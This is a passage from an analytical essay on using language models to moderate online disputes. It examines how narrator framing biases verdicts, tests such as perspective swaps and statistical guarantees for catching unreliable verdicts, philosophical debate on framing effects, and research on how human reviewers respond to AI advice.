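Bachar and colleagues use a second model that learns, from cases with known answers, which combinations of weak signals tend to accompany a mistake by the first model. The signals are the probability of the first model's chosen answer, that answer's lead over the runner-up, the entropy of the first model's answer probabilities in a single run, its stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" codes. Bachar and colleagues tested the second model on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages.

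On the texts, the trained predictor beat each individual signal for most models. With GPT-4o mini as the moderator, it ranked a right verdict above a wrong one 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 83.6 percent for the best individual signal. It also sent 148 of about 900 cases to people, instead of 331. Results on the videos were mixed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the predictor did worse than the signals it was built from, with a ranking score of 68.3 percent, down from 75.2. Asking the moderating models to reason step by step made them more confident without making their confidence more accurate.

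The reported savings count the benefit of catching an error twice. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, Bachar and colleagues put the cost at $127 if the platform trusts every verdict, $132 with the best single signal and $38 with their predictor. The $127 comes entirely from the 150 wrong verdicts in the test, at about 85 cents each. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of that, or 54 cents, so the predictor's 148 reviews alone would cost $80. The total is only $38 because their formula charges for each missed error and also subtracts the harm of each error caught.

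Solving the formula for the number of errors caught gives about 100 of the 150. Counting each cost once, 148 reviews and 50 missed errors cost about $122, only slightly less than trusting the model on every case. The predictor is still better than the single signals because it catches about as many errors with fewer than half as many reviews.

The saving is small because the ratio is 0.64, not because the predictor is bad. At that ratio, review can never save money on a yes-or-no question, because even tossing a coin would cost only 0.5L on average. With h = 2 and L = 50, the same 148 reviews and 50 missed errors would cost about 2,800, compared with 7,500 for trusting every verdict. Bachar and colleagues based L on the business a platform loses when mistakes drive customers away. Their estimate leaves out a user's lost income and a victim's fear, either of which would raise L considerably.

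A trained predictor could in principle learn about framing bias if its training cases included disputes told by the guilty party. In these tests, however, all the signals came from a single version of each text or video. A model that confidently favours the narrator would produce much the same signals whether the narrator was innocent or guilty.

### Five moderators made from one model

Another approach is to vary the judge's instructions. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano different priorities: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and gave its reasons. Software then measured how similar the reasons were. The copies counted as agreeing if at least four of the five made the same decision.

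Reasons and decisions combine into four patterns. The table shows how 1,000 English posts from a hate speech collection fell into them, and how much the collection's human annotators disagreed about the posts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pattern | Reasons | Decisions | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent agreement | Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
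| Divergent disagreement | Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak are most interested in convergent disagreement, where the copies mention the same considerations but weigh them differently. They suggest that these posts involve a conflict of values, which a better model would not resolve. One example is a post that accuses unnamed people of "destroying everything we built". The copies that stressed harm and community norms chose to remove it, and those that stressed free expression and the law chose to keep it. They concede that the copies may also have split because the post doesn't say who "these people" are.

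The patterns were moderately good at picking out the quarter of posts on which annotators disagreed most. Given one post from that quarter and one from the rest, the method ranked the more disputed post higher 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for repeated sampling of a single copy. When all five copies had the same instructions and differed only in their random choices, the patterns no longer did better than simply comparing the copies' reasons. This supports the GPT-4.1 finding that repeating a question helps less than changing how it is asked.

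The copies split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so a platform that sent every split to a person would automate less than a quarter of the verdicts. If it sent only convergent disagreements, people would review at most 127 of the 250 most disputed posts. The researchers chose the posts to represent different groups, so the copies might split less often on ordinary posts.

The larger problem for Odile is that all five copies would read the same complaint. The test is meant to find Huang's hard cases, the ones people disagree on, and it may do that. But if Ruud's framing biases all five copies in the same direction, their agreement will make the verdict look reliable.

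### What a statistical guarantee covers

None of these signals tells a platform how many of the accepted verdicts are wrong. Jung and colleagues show how to set a limit in advance. The platform chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable risk of missing that target. The method then looks for a threshold λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(model agrees with people | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

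To find the threshold, the platform needs a calibration set of a few hundred cases that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the disagreements among the cases that the model would decide and estimates how high the true disagreement rate might plausibly be. It stops before that upper estimate passes α.

The allowance for bad luck makes the test stricter than α alone would. Suppose α and δ are both 10 percent and the model would decide 300 of the calibration cases at some threshold. Thirty disagreements would be exactly 10 percent, but the true disagreement rate could easily be higher, so the method allows only about 22.

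Jung and colleagues measure a model's confidence by having it imitate five annotators. They show it a few judgments by one annotator, prompt it for a verdict, repeat this for the other four and average the results. Low confidence means that the imitated annotators disagree. The system starts with cheap models and passes a case to a stronger one only when their confidence is low.

The method was tested on comparisons of chatbot replies, with a target of 85 percent agreement with people. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78 percent of the time when it decided every comparison. The selective system decided 63.2 percent of the comparisons and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 trials, consistent with the chosen δ of 10 percent, the maximum allowed chance of missing the target. Accepting all verdicts in which GPT-4's confidence was at least 85 percent met the target in 0.1 percent of trials.

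The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it covers only agreement with human labels. If the people who labelled the calibration cases read only the complainant's account, they may have favoured the narrator too, and the model's verdicts could then meet the guarantee while sharing that bias.

The method also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues calibrated it on replies from one set of chatbots and tested it on replies from another, and it still met its targets more than 90 percent of the time. But those replies weren't designed to defeat the method. If attackers learn that reporting first helps them, guilty narrators will file a larger share of the forum's complaints than they did in the calibration set, and the old threshold will be too lenient.

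The guarantee holds only on average over all accepted verdicts, so it can hide failures in a small group, just as an audit's overall figure can. A forum can calibrate separately for each group only if it has enough labelled cases for each.

The tests also provide evidence about q in the cost rule. When several people judged the same comparisons, an average of 90.2 percent agreed with the majority on those the system decided, but only 81.5 percent did on those it declined to decide. If moderation is similar, reviewers will be least reliable on the cases sent to them, so the model's chance of error must be higher before a review is worth its cost.

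### Telling the dispute from the other side

Only a perspective swap test checks directly whether a verdict depends on the narrator. The forum could run it on each live case as well as in audits, once with Ruud as "Me" and once with Odile. If the model blames Odile both times, the verdict stands. If the two verdicts differ, for example because the model blames whoever is not "Me", the case goes to a person. Running each version three times and taking the majority verdict would stop a single stray answer from deciding the result.

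Swapping labels takes only a few extra model calls, but it leaves Ruud's complaint as he wrote it. To change how the story is told, the forum can have another model retell the complaint in the third person or ask Odile for her account. The model's retelling may change the content, as some of the rewrites in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study did. Odile's account may contain new facts, so a changed verdict would no longer prove that the telling made the difference, but the forum would need those facts anyway.

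A forum should not test whether a verdict is reliable by asking the model to imagine being each party in turn. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) did this with moral dilemmas, using a score that rises as the narrator's share of the blame falls. GPT-4o's average was 2.72 when it judged from outside, 3.30 when it imagined being the narrator and 1.82 when it imagined being the opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's scores moved in the same directions. A model that takes a side when told to play that side is following instructions, so the shift reveals little about how it would judge as a neutral moderator. A forum that tested this way would send people many cases that didn't need human review.

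In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, retelling disputes in the third person flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts. If a forum retold 10,000 disputes this way and verdicts flipped at the same rate, it would send the 2,730 disputes with changed verdicts to people and let the model decide the other 7,270, a coverage of 72.7 percent. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 230 hours, compared with more than 830 for reviewing every dispute.

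The 27.3 percent figure is not a sound basis for a platform's budget, because it comes from posts on an advice forum and the retelling changed more than the point of view. The Wikipedia quarrels are closer to moderation. A swap test on those would have sent at least 30 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's cases to human reviewers, but possibly as few as 1 percent of gpt-4.1-mini's.

The type of dispute may also matter. In *What Did They Mean?*, models went along with the account they were given in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person cases, a difference that could be due to chance. In disputes between teachers and students, they did so in 4 of 9 first-person cases and 0 of 9 third-person cases. These samples are too small to prove anything, but they give platforms a reason to separately test disputes between users and moderators, where one party also has power over the other.

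### Stable verdicts can still be wrong

The swap tests for only one fault. Even when the verdict stays the same, the model may have misread a joke, applied the wrong rule or lacked a message that would have explained the dispute. If Ruud abused Odile in private and neither telling mentions it, the model will blame her both times and the forum will accept the verdict.

The Wikipedia results show how many mistakes the swap test could miss. Suppose for simplicity that each of 1,000 quarrels has two speakers and that every change of verdict favours the narrator. At the experiment's rates with the attack visible, the models would blame the attacker both times in 585 quarrels, switch in 120 and blame the victim both times in 295. The swap test would send the 120 to people and accept the other 880. About 34 percent of the accepted verdicts would blame the wrong person, no better than the 33 percent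 error rate with all usernames left in place.

In reality, some verdicts change in the other direction, so the test would catch more errors than in this example. The annotated attacker is also not always the person most at fault. But the example shows that removing verdicts that depend on the narrator can leave the error rate among accepted verdicts almost unchanged. The swap test makes outcomes fairer to the parties by making them depend less on who complains first, but a platform needs other evidence that the remaining verdicts are right.

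The most direct evidence comes from having people review a random sample of the stable verdicts. Reviewers should see both parties' accounts and judge each case before learning the model's verdict. If they checked 400 of the 7,270 stable verdicts and found 40 wrong, the estimated error rate would be about 10 percent, give or take three points. With a margin of 0.04 and reviewers who are wrong 5 percent of the time, the cost rule would then favour sending the stable verdicts to people too, unless another signal could separate the correct ones from the wrong ones.

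## When a changed verdict is an error

The framing audit and the swap test both count a changed verdict against the model, which is fair only if the two versions describe the same case. Judges are supposed to change their minds when they learn something relevant, and a model that ignored everything the parties said would be a poor moderator. Supporters of human decisions, audits and selective automation disagree about what to do with an unreliable verdict, but they all need a way to distinguish one from a proper response to context.

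### One problem, two descriptions

Research on choice shows that describing the same options differently can change which one people choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of these people, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so the certain option now meant that 400 people would die. Only 22 percent chose it. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, counts framing effects, unlike priming effects, among the findings that have held up.

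In their 1986 paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman describe the principle of invariance, which says that our preference between options should not depend on how they are worded. They compare two descriptions of the same problem to two views of a landscape, where our judgment of which mountain is taller should not depend on where we stand. Two descriptions represent the same problem if the decision-maker, on reflection, would see them that way. Frame invariance applies this principle to moderation verdicts.

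In the disease problem, anyone can check that the two descriptions match by subtracting 200 from 600. Two versions of a complaint are harder to compare because the moderator did not witness the quarrel and has to work out what happened from the account, so a change in the account may change what it is reasonable to believe. Applying the principle to verdicts therefore requires distinguishing evidence from presentation. A change is evidence if it should alter a careful reader's view of a fact that matters under the rule. Any other change is presentation and should not affect the verdict.

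The strength of evidence can change. Suppose the forum puts the chance that Odile has been harassing Ruud at 50 percent. If complainants write "this isn't the first time" in 60 percent of true complaints and 40 percent of false ones, the sentence should raise that estimate to 60 percent. If people learn that the phrase works, and false complaints start to include it as often as true ones, it should no longer affect the estimate. A model that still gave it weight would be making an error, although its response was once reasonable.

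### Three changes to one complaint

Replacing Ruud's username with "Me" doesn't change what anyone wrote. At most, the label shows who filed the report. A fair judge would give the same verdict either way, because the forum's rule concerns what people wrote. Honest users may report more often than attackers do, but a judge who gave weight to the report itself would reward whoever filed first. If the label causes a model to change its verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, though the change alone doesn't show which.

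Retelling the complaint in the third person turns "I asked her to stop" into "Ruud asked her to stop". If the judge knows that the text is Ruud's own account reworded, nothing relevant has changed. But a judge who does not know this may take the text for a bystander's report, which deserves more trust than the word of someone with a stake in the outcome. The judge would have a sensible reason to change the verdict, but that reason would rest on a false belief that the forum created by hiding the source.

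Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the verdicts in 37.9 percent of their disputes were robust to surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. They conclude that models treat perspective as a cue to the social context. A forum that retells complaints should therefore state in the prompt that one party supplied the account, and check that the retelling keeps what only the narrator could know. For example, "I was exhausted and I snapped" contains a motive that "Odile snapped" leaves out. If the prompt names the source and the content is intact, a fair judge has no reason to change the verdict.

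Adding "this isn't the first time" introduces a factual claim that could lead a fair judge to change the verdict. The weight it deserves depends on who makes it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that narrators who admitted to a pattern of behaviour received more blame, which is reasonable, since people rarely invent faults of their own. When Ruud says it about Odile, the claim serves his interests. The forum can check it against her record instead of relying on the model's output.

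Even a true claim of this kind is relevant to only some of the questions in a dispute. It can justify a heavier penalty, and it may affect who is more to blame. It does not turn a civil remark into an insult, so a model that detected a personal attack in such a remark only because the claim was added would be making a mistake.

### Can a judgment that depends on framing be justified?

Philosophers have debated what framing effects mean for human moral judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, challenges the view that moral intuitions can be justified on their own, without support from other beliefs. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

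1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where these are unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified without confirmation from other beliefs.
2. If moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. In many circumstances, framing does influence people's moral intuitions.
4. We ought to know that premise 3 is true.
5. So in those circumstances our moral intuitions are not justified without such confirmation.

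In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) accepts premise 1 but argues that premise 2 holds only in a weaker form, so premise 3 has to claim more. A framing effect shows that some people's judgments depend on the frame. To show that intuitions are unreliable, Sinnott-Armstrong would have to show that any given judgment is likely enough to depend on it.

Demaree-Cotton estimates that likelihood from the gap between two groups. In one experiment she discusses, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. Participants judged his behaviour when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Among those who read the stranger version first, 88 percent rated the lie as worse when he told it to a friend, compared with 66 percent of those who read the friend version first. She infers a 22 percent chance that the order determined any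 one participant's judgment, and a 78 percent chance that it made no difference.

Across the experiments with significant framing effects, she finds that an average of 80 percent of judgments would have stayed the same. The risk of error she finds is well below the 45 percent that Sinnott-Armstrong considers too high for justification. She tentatively concludes that 80 percent reliability is enough for an initial justification, which later evidence could defeat. She also expects everyday moral judgments to be steadier than judgments about strange dilemmas, though she concedes this needs testing.

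One weakness of her estimate is that a gap between groups shows only the net change. If 20 of 100 people would switch in one direction and 15 in the other, the gap is 5 points, even though 35 people would change their minds. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that comparing separate groups is not enough to measure framing effects accurately. They tested the same people under different frames and report that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

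In the Wikipedia experiment, calling the attacker "Me" lowered the share of verdicts against the attacker by 8.2 points, so Demaree-Cotton's method would suggest that almost 92 percent of verdicts were stable. But the corruption rate implies that roughly 27.6 percent of verdicts changed, with many of the changes cancelling out. Some were noise, but that matters little to a user who lost an account because of one.

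McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argue that framing effects would cause trouble even if they changed only a minority of judgments, and only slightly. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that framing can change how strongly someone holds an intuition even when the intuition stays the same. In moderation, such a change could turn a warning into a thirty-day suspension. A flip rate for blame would not capture that difference, because the model's verdict on Odile is blame either way.

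Demaree-Cotton also questions whether every change in these experiments was morally irrelevant. Some experiments compared judgments about "you" with judgments about a stranger. In *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (2008), which supports Sinnott-Armstrong, the two differed by 25 points. She replies that people know their own motives and abilities, so "you" gives them information that a stranger's name, such as "John", does not. This reply does not excuse the "Me" effect, because the model has no more information about a person labelled "Me" than about the same person under a username.

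### A platform that cannot see which verdicts would have changed

Suppose Demaree-Cotton's 80 percent figure is right and also holds for a moderation model. That might be good enough for trusting moral intuitions in general, but if a platform suspended 1,000 people, about 200 of the suspensions would depend on who told the story or how. The platform could not identify those 200, so it could only tell each user that another telling would probably have led to the same result.

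The risk is also higher for some users than for others. Demaree-Cotton notes that a judgment in the direction the frame favours is more likely than average to depend on the frame, while a judgment in the opposite direction should not depend on it at all. She uses the average anyway because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame has influenced them. A platform can often identify the frame, because it has a record of who narrated and who won.

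Suppose both people in each of 1,000 two-person quarrels narrate it once, and every change of verdict favours the narrator. At the rates from the Wikipedia experiment, Llama-3.1-8B would side with the narrator in 1,301 of the 2,000 verdicts. In 602 of these, or 46 percent, it would have blamed the same person if the other party had told the story. For gpt-4.1-mini, the share is 2 percent. These percentages measure how often a verdict for the narrator depends on who narrates. Only one verdict in each conflicting pair has to be wrong, so we cannot compare them directly with Sinnott-Armstrong's limit of 45 percent for errors. But Odile lost to the narrator, and if the forum used Llama, the overall average would understate her reason to object.

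A real complaint may also contain several kinds of framing. Ruud's complaint might label him "Me", describe him as a loyal member and mention that he has been sleeping badly. If each independently had a 20 percent chance of determining the verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). Demaree-Cotton considers this objection and replies that nobody had studied how such frames interact.

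Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion allows for judgments that have independent confirmation. If a platform can run a swap test on a verdict, it does not need to decide whether 80 percent is enough. If it chooses not to run the test, a good average does little to justify relying on that verdict.

### When the speaker's identity matters

Some verdicts should change when only the speaker changes. Members of a group may use a slur for their own group to express pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming it, while the same sentence from an outsider may be an attack. The writer's membership in the group can therefore be evidence, even though a line such as "I'm gay myself" in an appeal is a self-description and so part of the framing. Creel and Hellman's point about like cases implies that the forum can only decide what counts as mere presentation by looking at the purpose of the rule.

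Chance and Chang tested nine moderation systems and general models on 300 posts that contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, assuming its author was also a member. In about 59 percent of the posts, most labellers considered the slur reclaimed. Agreement between the systems and these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

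The researchers then gave the general-purpose models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use and told them to assume the author belonged to the community. This helped some models and made others worse. They also added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang see this as a general lowering of scores, which increases the risk of missing real abuse, although the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed posts.

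The audit did not present the same post once as an insider's and once as an outsider's, so it cannot show whether the models respond properly to identity. Such a test would be useful, and a model could fail it by giving identical verdicts. But identity does not decide every case. Chance and Chang point out that members of a community sometimes use these words to demean one another. Platforms also rarely know who belongs to which group, and asking for proof would mean collecting very sensitive data. Chance and Chang suggest human review for categories where meaning depends on the speaker.

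Germani and Spitale (2025) gave language models identical texts attributed to different sources and found that the models' assessments depended on the attribution. Attribution should usually make no difference. The nationality of the supposed author, for example, is irrelevant to whether a message insults someone or whether an argument is sound. But the source could be evidence if the question is whether to believe an unsupported factual claim. A statement about a drug's side effects deserves more trust if it comes from the regulator that tested the drug than if it comes from an anonymous account. The platform therefore has to know which question the model is answering before it can call a response to the source a bias.

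### Context that changes the facts and context that changes the mood

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, treat sensitivity to context as potentially appropriate. They gave 22 models versions of 302 moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. Some changes spelled out the benefit of breaking the moral rule, for example by adding "to prevent greater loss of life". Others described the victims' suffering vividly. The rest replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family".

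Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, all three changes also made people more willing to break it. Family ties had the largest effect on people, at 12.2 points, followed by suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3. For most models, explicit benefits had the largest effect.

Some of these changes justify a different verdict better than others. Replacing strangers with family changes a fact, and many people think they owe more to their relatives. Spelling out a benefit that the reader could already infer mostly changes the presentation. A vivid description falls in between, since "terrified screams" may convey how bad the suffering is or merely make it harder to ignore. An overall measure of sensitivity therefore includes both responses that a fair judge might share and responses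 that violate the invariance principle. Comparing them with human responses does not separate the two kinds either, because people also changed their answers to the disease problem.

The right response also depends on the role of whoever decides. A parent may put a child before a stranger, but a moderator who leaves a friend's insult up is being unfair. A model could match people's reactions to family ties perfectly and still be a bad moderator if it enforced rules with the same partiality.

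A platform cannot judge a model's sensitivity to context from its answers to plain cases. Sauter and Schirmer found that models that followed the rules more strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not guarantee similar shifts either. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with the survey on only 35 percent of the originals, yet its responses to suffering correlated with people's at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50 percent, but its correlation was only 0.20. Twenty dilemmas are too few for precise comparisons, but the results give platforms a reason to test changed cases separately.

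Sauter and Schirmer can also raise or lower a model's sensitivity by adjusting its internal state, and they suggest that a legal system might want to lower it. Lowering it would help moderation only if the model responded less to presentation but still responded as much to evidence. A model made less sensitive to how frightened a complainant sounds might also give too little weight to what frightened them.

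### A reason the forum could put in the notice

The forum can separate evidence from presentation by imagining the notice it would send to Odile. If the forum owes her reasons for a serious penalty, it should be able to include the feature that changed the verdict among them. The published rules must make that feature relevant, and Odile must be able to dispute it. The table applies this test to features discussed above.

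| Feature that changed the verdict | Reason in the notice | Could the forum give it? |
|---|---|---|
| The complainant's label | "We called Ruud 'Me' in the transcript." | No |
| Grammatical person | "We read the complaint in the third person." | No |
| A declaration of innocence | "You said that you had done nothing wrong." | Only if the rules make an admission of fault relevant |
| Earlier conduct | "Our records show two earlier attacks." | Yes, for the penalty |
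| Membership of a group | "You used a slur against a group to which you do not belong." | Yes, if the rules exempt reclaimed use and the forum has good grounds for the claim |
| The author's nationality | "We would have allowed this remark from someone of another nationality." | No |

To apply the test, the forum has to identify the feature by experiment. It changes one thing at a time, repeats each version to allow for noise, and checks which change alters the verdict. Asking the model for its reasons is not enough. When Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt, the models' explanations adopted the wording of those definitions, whichever verdict they supported. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, even became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. Likewise, a model that blamed Odile because Ruud was "Me" could plausibly explain its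 verdict by citing her insult.

Sometimes the forum cannot isolate the feature that changed the verdict. A complete retelling may change the tone, the order of events and the amount of detail together, and perhaps none of these changes reproduces the flip alone. The forum then cannot give a reason for preferring one verdict to the other, and it should not impose a serious penalty based on either. Nor should it write a new rule to fit the result, such as a requirement to show remorse, and apply it to a quarrel that has already happened.

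A reason for changing a verdict can be relevant and still be false. "Ruud told us that this wasn't the first time" is relevant, but Odile may have a good answer to it. The forum should therefore send her the claim and consider her answer before it decides.

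## Whether human reviewers correct the problem

If the forum hands Odile's case to a moderator, the moderator reads the same report the model read, with Ruud's messages under "Me" and his two added lines. Case review and selective automation both rely on the moderator to judge the quarrel better than the model. The moderator may judge it no better, either because the framing sways people too or because people who have seen the model's verdict tend to go along with it.

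### Are people steadier than models?

Farzi and colleagues varied the narrator for four models but did not test human judges, so their experiment cannot show that a human moderator would do better. People also tend to accept a narrator's view as neutral, which is some reason to doubt that a moderator would.

Framing also changed about a fifth of people's moral judgments in the experiments that Demaree-Cotton reviewed. Those tasks differ too much from the Wikipedia quarrels for us to rank people against models, but a moderator whose verdicts changed that often would be much less consistent than gpt-4.1-mini was.

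Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, came closer to testing moderators. They took 100 real disputes between customers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review site whose users vote on such cases. They kept the core facts and altered one party's statement at a time, for example by adding a threat, a reference to platform rules or an irrelevant detail. Fifty members of the public each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale, from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer. Half also saw advice they believed came from an AI.

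Among the 25 people without advice, five of the ten kinds of alteration shifted verdicts significantly, always towards the merchant. Offers of compensation raised the share of "support the merchant" answers by 15.5 percentage points. That may be reasonable, since an offer to make amends is some evidence of how the merchant behaved. Irrelevant additions to customers' statements, such as a mention of a broken lift in a complaint about a bakery, raised support for merchants by almost 12 points, which is harder to defend.

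Adding threats, compensation or references to rules to either party's statement moved verdicts towards the merchant. Li, Tu and colleagues attribute this to the merchant's greater power, and one participant called customers' threats emotional and merchants' threats official. But all ten comparisons use the same 224 verdicts on unaltered disputes. If chance made those verdicts slightly too favourable to customers, every alteration would seem to help merchants. Only the effects of threats and compensation remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running ten tests. The study always showed both parties' statements, so it measures the effect of wording, not the advantage of being the only party to give an account.

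Professional experience may not protect people from framing either. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while students in the same experiment responded much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked.

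The human result is imprecise because each version had only about eight judges, but it suggests that a line about how badly Ruud has slept could sway an experienced moderator more than it sways a model. Such details may still affect GPT-4o in other settings. In this test it judged a stranger in a formal case, whereas the models that were told about a lonely or distressed user became more lenient towards that user.

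It is also unclear whether the judges were wrong. A Washington Post commentary, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their "superior wisdom". On the forum, sympathy for Odile might justify shortening her suspension, but not finding that she never wrote the insult.

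### What people do with a machine's verdict

A moderator who starts from the model's answer can also misjudge when to overrule it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials may use their own discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that nearly all the evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can tell when to overrule an algorithm.

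Automation bias takes two forms in the reviewed research. People overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or they follow its advice despite evidence against it. Training and explicit instructions to check the system do not remove the bias. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

People also overrule algorithms when they should not. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A forum therefore cannot measure how good its reviewers are by how often they disagree with the model. It also cannot rely on the model's explanations, which in some experiments increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

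Green thinks the job itself is the problem. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This argument fits risk scores better than forum quarrels, because a moderator can read what Odile and Ruud wrote, while a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will offend again. Green also mentions one evaluation of a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, where staff did override many of the algorithm's errors.

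Whether a person improves on an AI seems to depend on which of them is better at the task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The pooled results use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation.

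The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When the AI was the stronger of the two, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When people were stronger, the combination beat them by 0.46. One study in the review shows both outcomes with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each task:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
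|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the machine. This favours experienced moderators on topics they understand. A volunteer who knows the gardening forum may resemble the bird spotters, while a contractor who reads one quarrel from an unfamiliar community may be more like the people who judged hotel reviews.

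Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage, so the figures may contain undetected errors. The results match the earlier review's pattern, although the two reviews share almost no studies. Both reviews measure general performance, so neither shows whether a platform's reviewers remove a bias towards the narrator. Accuracy could improve while most of the remaining mistakes still favoured the person who complained.

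### Reviewers who see bad advice

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave people wrong AI advice. The 450 participants, members of the public in Germany, reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and chose the law each post broke. One group saw a single AI recommendation with a short explanation, another saw AI arguments for and against several laws with no recommendation, and a third had no help. Each person with AI help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

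When the advice was wrong, 46 percent of people given a single recommendation chose the right law, compared with 74 percent of people who saw arguments on both sides. When the advice was right, people given the recommendation did slightly better, at 86.7 percent against 82.0, but the difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these results mean that people choose correctly more often with arguments on both sides once the advice is wrong more than about 14 percent of the time. The models in the Wikipedia experiment failed to blame the annotated attacker in a third of neutral cases, well above that threshold.

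Choosing the right rule did not lead people to choose milder penalties. When the bad advice pointed to a law that was too broad, 91.7 percent of the people who saw both sides still chose a severe measure, compared with 81.5 percent of those given a recommendation. That difference, too, could be due to chance. A moderator could likewise correct the model's finding about Odile and still suspend her for too long.

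*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives more encouraging results. In a default judgment, a court rules against someone who has not answered a claim. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. With its help, they accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from the bad. On most requirements, aided reviewers did at least as well as the AI alone, avoiding the loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was stronger. This is likely because reviewers can check specific requirements against a file, which is much harder to do with a question like "Who behaved worse?"

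Framing and machine advice can also reinforce each other. In *Power Echoes*, the effect of citing a rule roughly doubled when people received supposed AI advice, which Li, Tu and colleagues had written themselves using the verdicts and reasons of Dianping's users. The effect of threats, however, fell by more than half, from 0.46 to 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers also count compensation and padding among the biases that the advice reduced, but those effects hardly changed within the two groups, going from 0.38 to 0.36 for compensation and from 0.27 to 0.26 for padding.

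Participants with advice also became significantly more favourable to merchants when a statement contained a web link, even though the links led nowhere. Without advice, links had made no significant difference. One participant said citations seemed more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although no AI had verified anything. A moderator who reads Ruud's claim that this wasn't the first time could likewise assume that the model had checked Odile's record.

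### A reviewer who only takes the blame

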